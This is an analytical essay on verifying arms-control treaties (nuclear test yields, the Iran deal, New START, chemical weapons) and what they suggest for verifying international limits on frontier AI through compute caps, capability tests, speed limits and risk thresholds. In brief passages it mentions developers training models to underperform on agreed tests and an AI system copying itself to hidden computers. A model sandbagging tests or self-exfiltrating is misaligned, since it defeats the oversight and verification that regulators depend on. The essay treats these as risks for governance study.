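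Rayleigh waves provided a check. They travel along the Earth's surface and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada, so they need no such correction. Evernden and Marsh compared both kinds of wave for 33 Soviet tests. With the Nevada formula, the P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the Rayleigh waves did. A correction of 0.45 made the two agree for the tests in Kazakhstan. Even so, the five largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons, and Evernden and Marsh had to argue that slight errors in the formulas could explain the excess.

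The pattern across all the tests was more informative than any single test. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about 10 had a best yield estimate that might exceed 150 kilotons, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. This would be expected if both countries were testing right up to the limit, since about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will have estimates slightly above it. Statistical studies, including some at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

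The government's usual figure for the uncertainty in these estimates was a factor of two, so an estimate of 150 kilotons meant somewhere between 75 and 300 with 95% confidence. This left less room for cheating than the range suggests, because a state could not choose which way a random error would go. Most seismologists thought that newer methods could already reduce the factor to about 1.5. With that uncertainty, a 200-kiloton test has roughly one chance in twelve of reading below 150, and two such tests have less than one chance in a hundred of both reading below it. Using the wrong correction for the rock was a more serious problem, because it shifted every estimate in the same direction, and more tests would not average out the error. Settling the correction required a calibration explosion, whose yield both sides knew.

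The treaty's protocol provided for this by requiring each country to hand over data on the geology of its test areas and on two calibration explosions in each. But the protocol would take effect only on ratification, and the US Senate refused to ratify the treaty, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions well enough. Many experts also questioned the value of data the Soviet Union would supply about itself, because the treaty had no independent way of checking them. For more than a decade, both governments said they were keeping to the limit, although neither had ratified the treaty.

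### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yields of nuclear tests on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave. The method was supposed to be accurate to a factor of 1.3, but an error of one metre in the position of the hole could shift the result by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX also required foreign technicians to attend every test. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismology would work as well after calibration at the Soviet test site, and that CORRTEX was a good way to do that calibration.

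In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to test their methods of measuring nuclear yields on each other's explosions. A White House statement of 17 August 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988) announced the first test, in Nevada. The second followed near Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and both sides measured both explosions on site. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, notes that the official results stayed classified, but that the New York Times reported an American measurement of 115 kilotons for the Soviet explosion and a Soviet measurement of 122. The two figures differ by about 6%, and both agreed with what Sykes and a colleague had calculated from seismic waves.

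*Joint Verification Experiment*, an online history of cooperation between the countries' weapons laboratories, credits the exercise with making ratification possible in 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technicians in Nevada, thought personal contact with American nuclear physicists mattered more than any measuring technique. Such remarks are common at anniversaries, but the laboratories' scientists had never worked together before. AI companies and their suppliers have taken an interest in the episode, and Amodo names it as an inspiration for its verification work. In an equivalent for AI, American and Chinese engineers might measure the same training run with both countries' instruments.

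The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, about seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test, so the Americans never measured a Soviet explosion under the rules that had taken sixteen years to settle. Sykes later estimated that five Soviet tests between 1976 and mid-1988 had yields of 157 to 170 kilotons. He considered all of them consistent with compliance, though he could not exclude an excess of 10% or less. An excess that small has little military value when the limit is this high, and a government that had said so in 1974 might have avoided much of the dispute.

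### The Iran nuclear deal

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a nuclear weapon needs about 90%. Centrifuges raise the percentage by spinning uranium gas at high speed, and the same machines can enrich uranium for either purpose. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions.

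Under its nuclear deal, Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched gas. For ten years, it would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. The negotiators chose this combination of limits so that Iran, if it began to cheat, would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. This "breakout time" was two or three months before the deal.

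A rough calculation shows how the limits add up to a year. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Making about 28 kg of 90% uranium, enough for a bomb, takes some 5,400 units if the work starts from natural uranium. Each of Iran's old centrifuges supplied about 0.9 units a year, so the permitted number supplied about 4,550. Starting with the permitted stockpile would save Iran about 900 units:

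breakout time = (5,400 − 900) ÷ 4,550 ≈ 1 year

The calculation also shows why a limit on the enrichment level alone would not have been enough. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67% takes more than two-thirds of the effort needed to reach 90%, so a country with a few tonnes of reactor fuel and plenty of centrifuges is close to a bomb. Iran could keep only 300 kg, about a quarter of what one bomb would require.

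Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored Iran's whole nuclear supply chain, from uranium mines to the workshops that made centrifuge parts. A hidden enrichment plant would have needed its own secret source of uranium and centrifuge parts. If Iran refused the inspectors access to a suspicious site, a fixed procedure would settle the dispute within 24 days. Iran also shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia, so it could no longer use that material.

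The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits on enrichment. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, objecting that its main limits would expire and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles. Iran kept within the limits for another year, then broke them openly and in stages. It exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019 and began enriching to 60% in April 2021. It had more than 400 kg of uranium at that level by June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The United Nations restored its sanctions that September.

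The inspections worked as the negotiators intended. They could show the Americans that Iran was complying, but Iran still had no assurance that the next American president would comply. The year of warning the deal created remained useful afterwards because it gave the world time to watch and argue about each of Iran's later steps, though the arguments did not produce a new agreement.

### New START

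New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Some of its counting rules were deliberately crude. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, though some can carry more than a dozen, because neither side routinely keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers.

Satellites can count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile, so each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. On a typical visit to a missile base, the hosts declared the number of warheads on every missile there. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened it and showed them the warheads under covers that hid their design. If one missile in ten carried an extra warhead, ten random picks would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of finding at least one such missile.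 The two countries also exchanged full lists of their weapons twice a year and notified each other whenever they moved or converted one. They had sent more than 25,000 notifications by the time the system broke down.

New START broke down gradually. The United States and Russia halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, while promising to stay within the limits. From then on the United States relied on its own intelligence, which was a poor way to count warheads inside missiles. The two governments had already used the single five-year extension allowed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

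### Missile factories, germs and nerve agents

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had a similar-looking first stage. A plant at Votkinsk, a town west of the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, so the United States needed a way to tell them apart. American inspectors moved to Votkinsk in 1988 and watched the factory gate day and night without going inside, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile had to stop, and the Americans could X-ray a missile container as it left. The two sides argued about the X-ray machine until they agreed that the image would show only part of the missile. Americans stayed at Votkinsk until 2009, in the later years under a different treaty. The INF Treaty's own inspections had ended in 2001,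 so inspectors could not help when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 over that accusation.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons outright but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, signed it and then expanded its own weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people behind a civilian front called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders disputed the cause until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Member states spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American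 drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members some of the strongest inspection rights in any treaty. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The other member has no right to refuse, but it may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. No member has ever demanded such an inspection. Britain did not demand one after the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, for which it blamed Russia, and neither did the governments that accused Syria of gassing its own people. An accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, may have to reveal how it got its information, and can expect a demand to inspect its own territory in return.

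The convention's routine inspections have been much more useful. Inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023, and they regularly go into private chemical plants. These routine visits probably deter violations more than an inspection right that no government dares to use.

### Why are such agreements rare?

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why states seldom agree not to arm. Weapons are expensive, and two rivals who both arm could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply through such an agreement.

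Their explanation is that monitoring reveals two things at once. It reveals whether a state is complying, and it reveals what an enemy would need to know in order to attack, such as where the weapons are and how well they are protected. Let *t* be the amount that inspections expose. An agreement needs *t* to be high enough to catch cheating and low enough to be safe for the state under inspection:

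*t* needed to verify ≤ *t* ≤ *t* that endangers security

If verifying an agreement requires more inspection than a state can allow without endangering its security, no level of inspection will work, even if both governments sincerely want a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, in the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their count, these contests account for almost 40% of all global arming over the past two centuries. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors even after his government had destroyed most of its forbidden weapons, partly because he feared that inspections would help the United States find and overthrow him. American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on his security services.

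The trade-off explains much of the unusual verification design in the treaties that succeeded. Analysing radioactive debris was the most accurate way to measure a nuclear test's yield, with an error of about 10%, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment it might have revealed sensitive details of the weapon's design. The two countries instead measured yield using buried cables that the blast crushed. The covers on New START's warheads and the partial X-ray at Votkinsk also let inspectors answer one question without learning much else. Each of these methods reduced what a country had to reveal for verification, and so allowed an agreement that would otherwise have been impossible.

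The theory does not explain everything. The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets fairly well, yet governments have left its strongest tool unused for political reasons. The Iran deal also set a level of inspection that both sides could accept, but still failed. Iran's later behaviour does fit the theory. After the bombing of June 2025, Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping the attackers, and Iran restricted the agency's inspectors.

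With AI, the trade-off could be more severe. Unlike a missile inspector, who only sees the weapon, an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model. The secrets also belong to companies, whose competitors would pay a great deal for them.

### How far does the nuclear analogy hold?

The analogy is strongest for physical inputs. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make, and frontier AI depends on advanced chips in the same way. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Inspectors could follow chips from the factory to the data centre much as the IAEA followed uranium from the mine. A hidden AI project would then have to obtain its chips secretly, just as a hidden enrichment plant would have needed secret uranium and centrifuges. A limit on computation would rest on estimates,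 as in the test-ban dispute, and two countries with different chips and software could make the same sort of systematic error as seismologists made about Kazakh rock.

The analogy weakens once a developer has trained a model. Iran could ship out 11 tonnes of uranium and no longer have it, but a developer that hands over a model may have kept a copy, and inspectors can't check for one by weighing what remains, as they can with uranium.

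Private companies build frontier AI, whereas states own nuclear arsenals, so the best precedent for involving AI companies in an agreement is the Chemical Weapons Convention. American chemical manufacturers helped negotiators design its inspections and supported ratification, partly because countries outside the convention would face trade restrictions. However, those firms were not trying to make what the convention prohibited, while an AI company under a limit would be giving inspectors access to its main business.

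Civilian uses make limits harder to negotiate for the same reason. The exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions took about twenty-five times as long to negotiate as the original test limit, even though there was little demand for civilian uses such as digging canals. By contrast, more than a billion people use AI. Governments were able to limit large nuclear tests once the military had lost interest in them, but they would be limiting AI when companies and armies want it most.

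AI also changes faster than treaties do. A 150-kiloton explosion was as powerful in 1990 as it had been in 1974, so the limit still made sense after sixteen years of argument. A fixed cap on training runs would become a weaker limit within a few years, so an AI agreement would need a way to revise its numbers without a new ratification, which none of these three agreements really had.

Most of this experience also comes from the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. China took no part in the bilateral treaties, although it helped to negotiate the Iran deal and accepts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American and Chinese authors, draws on past cooperation for lessons and examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. A claim such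 as "no test exceeded 150 kilotons" is concrete enough to check, unlike "this model is safe".

The last difference is that arms control mainly guards against governments that decide to cheat, while a country could keep every limit in an AI agreement and still lose control of a system that nobody meant to be dangerous. The test-ban negotiators did allow for accidents, because a new bomb sometimes explodes with more force than its designers predict. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations and would not count as violations. But because an AI accident could happen within the limits, a numerical limit is less reassuring for AI than it was for bombs. Governments that believe in the danger also have a reason to comply that they never had with nuclear tests, since breaking the limit would put their own people at risk.

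## What should the limit be measured in?

The test-ban negotiators could negotiate a number because both sides already measured explosions in kilotons. AI has no equivalent unit. Proposals would limit one of four things: the compute developers use for training, what finished models can do in tests, how fast models improve, or how much AI research AI systems do themselves. Training compute is the easiest to count, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The share of AI research done by AI is much closer to what worries people such as Amodei, but outsiders can hardly check it.

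| Measure | What a party would declare | How another party could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The planned FLOP of each large run and the chips it will use | Count the chips and compare their speed and running time with the declared total |
| Tested capabilities | Each new model's scores on agreed tests | Repeat the tests on the same model |
| Speed of progress | Scores and completion dates for successive models | Test every model in the series, including unreleased ones |
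| AI's share of AI research | Which research tasks AI does, and with how much human help | Interview staff and read internal records |

### Training compute and the treaty drafts

A limit on training compute assumes that more computation produces more capable models, and that more capable models are more dangerous. Experience has mostly supported the first assumption. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law, but it is only an observed regularity and could break down. The great practical advantage of a compute limit is that developers plan large training runs in advance, so a government can forbid one before a dangerous model exists.

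*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the thresholds that governments and researchers have proposed. The European Union's AI Act puts models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a category of "systemic risk". President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a vetoed Californian bill used the same figure. Proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds. MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4.

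Four draft agreements show the range of proposals. Miotti (2023) set out one of the earliest in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Tolga Bilge wrote the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Scholefield and colleagues review before proposing a third, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the fourth, MIRI's draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

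| Draft | Extra controls above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| Bilge | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and only a joint international laboratory may go higher | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| MIRI | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for post-training |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A level that government institutes would set | No fixed level |

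Miotti calls the lower line the Danger Threshold. Developers of systems above it would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security. States would forbid anyone to develop, transfer, possess or use a system above the higher line, the Moratorium Threshold. Read literally, this ban would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale. The draft also bans human-level AI regardless of compute, but gives no test for recognising it.

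Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise. Without a rule for converting between these formats, two countries could both count honestly and still disagree by a large factor about the size of a training run.

MIRI's researchers chose low thresholds because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Their ban would cover training runs like that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code, data and an estimate of the FLOP, and get approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. An international technical body would then monitor the run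 and could pause it.

The same draft limits unregistered chips. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to move it to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and would suit a well-funded university laboratory. At the speed assumed earlier for the chips of countries A and B, such a cluster would take about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, six months to reach 10<sup>23</sup> and five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. That leaves a comfortable margin against a secret pre-training run but a much thinner one for post-training.

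The Conditional AI Safety Treaty does not set a threshold itself. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would set and revise it. They would also examine models above the threshold during training, and if they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause. Diplomats would not have to agree on a figure that will soon be out of date. But two rival governments would sign without knowing what they had agreed to forbid, and they would depend on their institutes reaching the same verdict about a model that one of them badly wants to finish.

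In 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement. By early December 2026 they had not done so. Red lines, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, are easier to explain to the public than limits measured in FLOP. But inspectors would still need something to measure before a system crosses such a line, because the system may be hard to recall afterwards.

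### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

Suppose that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every *N* months, because researchers find better training methods. A cap that stays the same on paper then allows more and more. After *t* months, its value in terms of the methods available when states signed the agreement is:

effective cap = original cap × 2<sup>*t* ÷ *N*</sup>

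*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study, gives a wide range for *N*, from about 2 to 22 months. The table shows the effect on a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP after three years.

| Compute needed halves every | Cap loosens by a factor of | Equivalent run with the original methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 3 | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 12 months | 8 | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
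| 8 months | 23 | 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 4 months | 512 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, then after three years a legal training run could produce a model that would have needed 23 times the permitted compute at the start. Something like this has already happened. DeepSeek-R1 came out less than two years after GPT-4 and is much better at mathematics and programming, although its developer used less than half as much compute.

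States could respond by lowering the cap, but they would have to halve it every eight months to keep the permitted capability constant. Miotti's draft provides for a review conference at least once a year, and a cap left unchanged for a year would be 2.8 times too loose. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who recommend a revision every couple of months, which would keep the error below 20%. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

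Lowering the cap eventually brings it within reach of ordinary computers. After three years at this rate, the cap would have to fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which a 16-chip cluster of the kind MIRI would leave unregistered could reach in 80 days. Governments would then have to register smaller clusters, which are far more numerous.

This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover more efficient AI chips, ways of making them, ways of spreading training across distant computers, and methods that would greatly raise general capabilities or greatly reduce the compute they need. Some of this research would continue under supervision and some would be illegal. As a precedent, MIRI cites the American doctrine that certain nuclear information is "born secret". The restrictions address the erosion directly, but they are much more intrusive than a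 limit on chips and much harder to check, since a good idea for an algorithm can be worked out on a whiteboard.

The three-year figures may be somewhat too pessimistic. The 2024 study found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had. A cap would stop that growth, and it might also slow improvement in algorithms, because researchers often need large experiments to learn which new methods work.

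### The acceleration at OpenAI

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gave probability *p* to the piece that came next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*. A model that gave that piece a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 25% has a loss of 1.39, so a lower loss means better predictions. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over a long text. Its exponential is called perplexity, and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

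*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed this record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

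The reduction in loss that took three years at the old rate, 0.066, takes about five months at the new one. If the whole acceleration came from better algorithms, a cap that negotiators expected to last three years would be out of date before its first annual review.

But OpenAI may also have used more compute, and a cap would have prevented that part of the improvement. A curve of loss against release dates cannot separate the two causes. The forum user gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a stock of underused computing power in quick succession (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). If so, the steep fall in loss is partly OpenAI making up for delayed progress and should not last. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks greater efficiency is a very large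 part of the wider acceleration in AI research, and would therefore rather base pacing on loss than on compute.

It is also unclear how much the fall in loss matters. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of AI capability show no similar break. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, the small pieces of text they produce one after another. If so, a model could get better at single predictions without getting equally better at long tasks.

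Negotiators therefore cannot safely write a halving time into a treaty. If developers had to declare both the compute used for each model and the model's loss, inspectors could estimate the current rate of erosion and adjust the cap to match.

### Inference, which a training limit misses

A limit on training also leaves out the compute used to run a finished model. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that lawmakers in the United States, Europe and China largely assumed that more advanced AI would come from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. Running more steps can often produce better answers from the same model.

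The imaginary country A shows how large this gap is. Its million chips perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> useful operations a day. Under a training cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, one day of inference would use 35 times as much compute as the largest legal training run. A could run enormous numbers of copies of a permitted model for cyberattacks or AI research without breaking the cap.

Inference is also part of how developers now train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, which takes most of the compute, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. Developers also use older models to write training material for newer ones. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Newer methods can use a lot of compute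 and make models much more capable, but current rules often don't count them.

Experts disagree about whether a threshold should include post-training and inference. Including post-training seems clearly right, and MIRI's draft sets a separate, stricter limit for it. Inference is harder to limit because the same chips serve office workers, hospitals and AI researchers. A cap on all inference would ration AI for everyone, which is more than most advocates of a slowdown want. If ordinary use were exempt, inspectors would have to find out what the models are doing.

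### Tested capabilities

A limit on capabilities would apply to what a model can do, however its developer achieved it. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit, and it would cover gains from reasoning as long as testers gave the model enough time to think. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026 includes such a rule. According to Parekh, it would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

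The tests are the weak point. Scholefield and colleagues call the evaluation of AI models an immature science. Small changes to a prompt's wording can significantly alter a model's performance, and testers cannot anticipate every way a model could do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

Results can be hard to interpret even when the tests work. Scholefield and colleagues discuss an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may answer difficult biology questions and still be of little help to an amateur who wants to make a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would persuade sceptics, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could build a bioweapon with a model's help. Miotti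 and his co-author Akash Wasil would require developers to supply positive evidence that a model is safe. That rule is much stricter, and perhaps no frontier model could satisfy it with current methods.

These problems become worse between rival states. A developer that knows the agreed tests could train a model to do badly on them. Testers also need a finished or half-finished model, and once one exists, a government may be tempted to keep it whatever the results are.

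Pachocki proposes pretraining loss as a common measure instead. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies would agree on a shared series of limits, defined by loss together with other measures. Before passing any of them, a company would first have to reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring how its AI behaves. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

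Loss is attractive because it is a single number that developers already calculate. But it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a model just within the limit could become much more capable afterwards. Comparing models from two countries would also require measuring their loss on the same text. If that text were public, developers could train on it and lower their loss without making their models any better. If it were instead secret code belonging to OpenAI, a Chinese company's model could be measured on it only if the company handed its model to Americans or received the code. A company could also hide its progress by reporting the loss of an older model.

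### Speed of progress

A speed limit would let capabilities rise by no more than an agreed amount each year. Governments might agree that they need more time to prepare for danger even if they cannot agree on where it begins.

A limit on the speed of AI progress would require someone to measure that speed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Epoch found a 40% acceleration in that measure, starting in October 2024. An early-2026 forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, used METR's updated data to calculate that time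 horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. That means they doubled every 3.6 months rather than every 7.6, an acceleration of about 110%.

Estimates that range from 40% to 110% would be a poor basis for accusing a country of breaking a treaty. One problem, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues, is that none of these scales has a natural unit. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100, and points on the Epoch index have the same defect. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4, so the scores would not reveal a small violation.

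The limit's effect also depends on whether it covers the world's best score or each company's. The blogger nostalgebraist broke the overall trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). The acceleration in 2024 came mostly from OpenAI, as it introduced reasoning models and overtook its competitors. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor of about two, but only in late 2025. If a treaty limited how fast the world's best score could rise, a company in second place could advance as fast as it liked until it took the lead. A limit on each company would prevent this, but it would also preserve the companies' ranking from when the treaty began.

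### AI's share of AI research

Much of the fear about speed concerns automated AI research, so a treaty could instead limit AI's share of the work.

Companies have begun to publish figures on this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But code output can grow eightfold without progress growing as much. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic also proposed ways to monitor the pace of development.

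Most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic from outside judged that its progress on well-specified tasks had sped up roughly twofold, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers advance faster. Even with that evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained quite uncertain about the speedup. If Anthropic will not publish such evidence even after inviting assessors in, the American government is unlikely to let it show the evidence to Chinese inspectors.

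The measure is also easy to cheat. If AI were allowed to do at most half of the research, a company might pay people to approve each of its models' suggestions and count the result as human work.

### Amodei's speed limit

The speed limit that Amodei proposed in November 2026 avoids measuring AI's share. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei points out that companies have used AI to improve AI for years, for instance to filter training data or make calculations on chips more efficient. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which then builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full" recursive self-improvement and wants a legal line well short of it.

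His limit is a waiting period. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Gould and Bostock quote his comparison of the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days, during which staff can use the new model for safety and security work.

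This is a proposal for American law, but it could be adapted for a treaty. Each party would declare when it finished a model and when its researchers began to use it, and inspectors could compare these dates with computer logs. Dates are simpler to check than percentages, but it is difficult to decide what they apply to. Developers refine a model in stages, so it is often unclear when training ends, and safety research overlaps with capabilities research. A company could also improve its models in many small steps, none of them "significant", and never have to wait.

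In Lifland's projections for the AI Futures Project, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, even if the rule applied to every small improvement. His group supports the idea but would like a longer wait.

It presents a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research and development as more promising. Unlike a limit on training runs, such a cap would cover both experiments and the inference of AI systems working as researchers, and customers could go on using AI as before. But better algorithms would still weaken it, and inspectors would need to distinguish chips used for research from chips used to serve customers.

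## How much risk of losing control could states agree to accept?

Rules based on compute, test scores or waiting periods limit the danger from AI only indirectly. States could instead limit it directly by agreeing on a risk threshold, a maximum probability of a defined harm over a defined period. For example, countries A and B might each promise to keep the chance that their AI causes a loss of control below 0.1% a year. Regulators have used figures like this for reactors and aircraft for decades, but nobody can yet estimate the probability for AI well enough to enforce a threshold between rivals.

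### What the parties would have to define

A and B would have to agree what the number measures before they could argue about its value. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the choices involved, drawing on the rules for aviation, shipping, nuclear power and other industries.

A and B would probably start by defining the harm. In the widest sense, the July attack on Hugging Face was a loss of control, so a limit of 0.1% a year on all such incidents would have looked impossible to meet within months. A limit on human extinction alone would not cover an attack that shut down hospitals on three continents. A definition in between might cover AI systems that nobody can stop for a week and that kill 1,000 people or do $100 billion of damage. The more kinds of disaster a definition includes, the higher the limit must be to remain equally strict. American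 regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. When they merged the three into one limit, they set it at 100 in a million, which left the overall level about the same.

The period a limit covers matters just as much. The AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month comes to 11% a year, and to 70% if it continued for ten years. Koessler and colleagues think twelve months might suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle, though it would leave out harm that takes longer to develop. A model might copy itself to hidden computers in one year and do damage three years later. A and B could deal with this by counting harm from the date of the decision that caused it.

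States would also need a rule for deciding which of them a risk is attributed to. If a company in country A publishes a model's weights and someone in country B runs the model and loses control of it, each country can blame the other. A common legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the activity in question, but here both the company's release and the user's actions were necessary for the harm. Rival states could also use each other's models to justify their own. A could argue that its new model hardly increases the danger because B already has one like it, and B could say the same about its next model. The total risk would then rise even though each new model seemed to add little. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could use the same argument to excuse their own recklessness by pointing to their competitors'.

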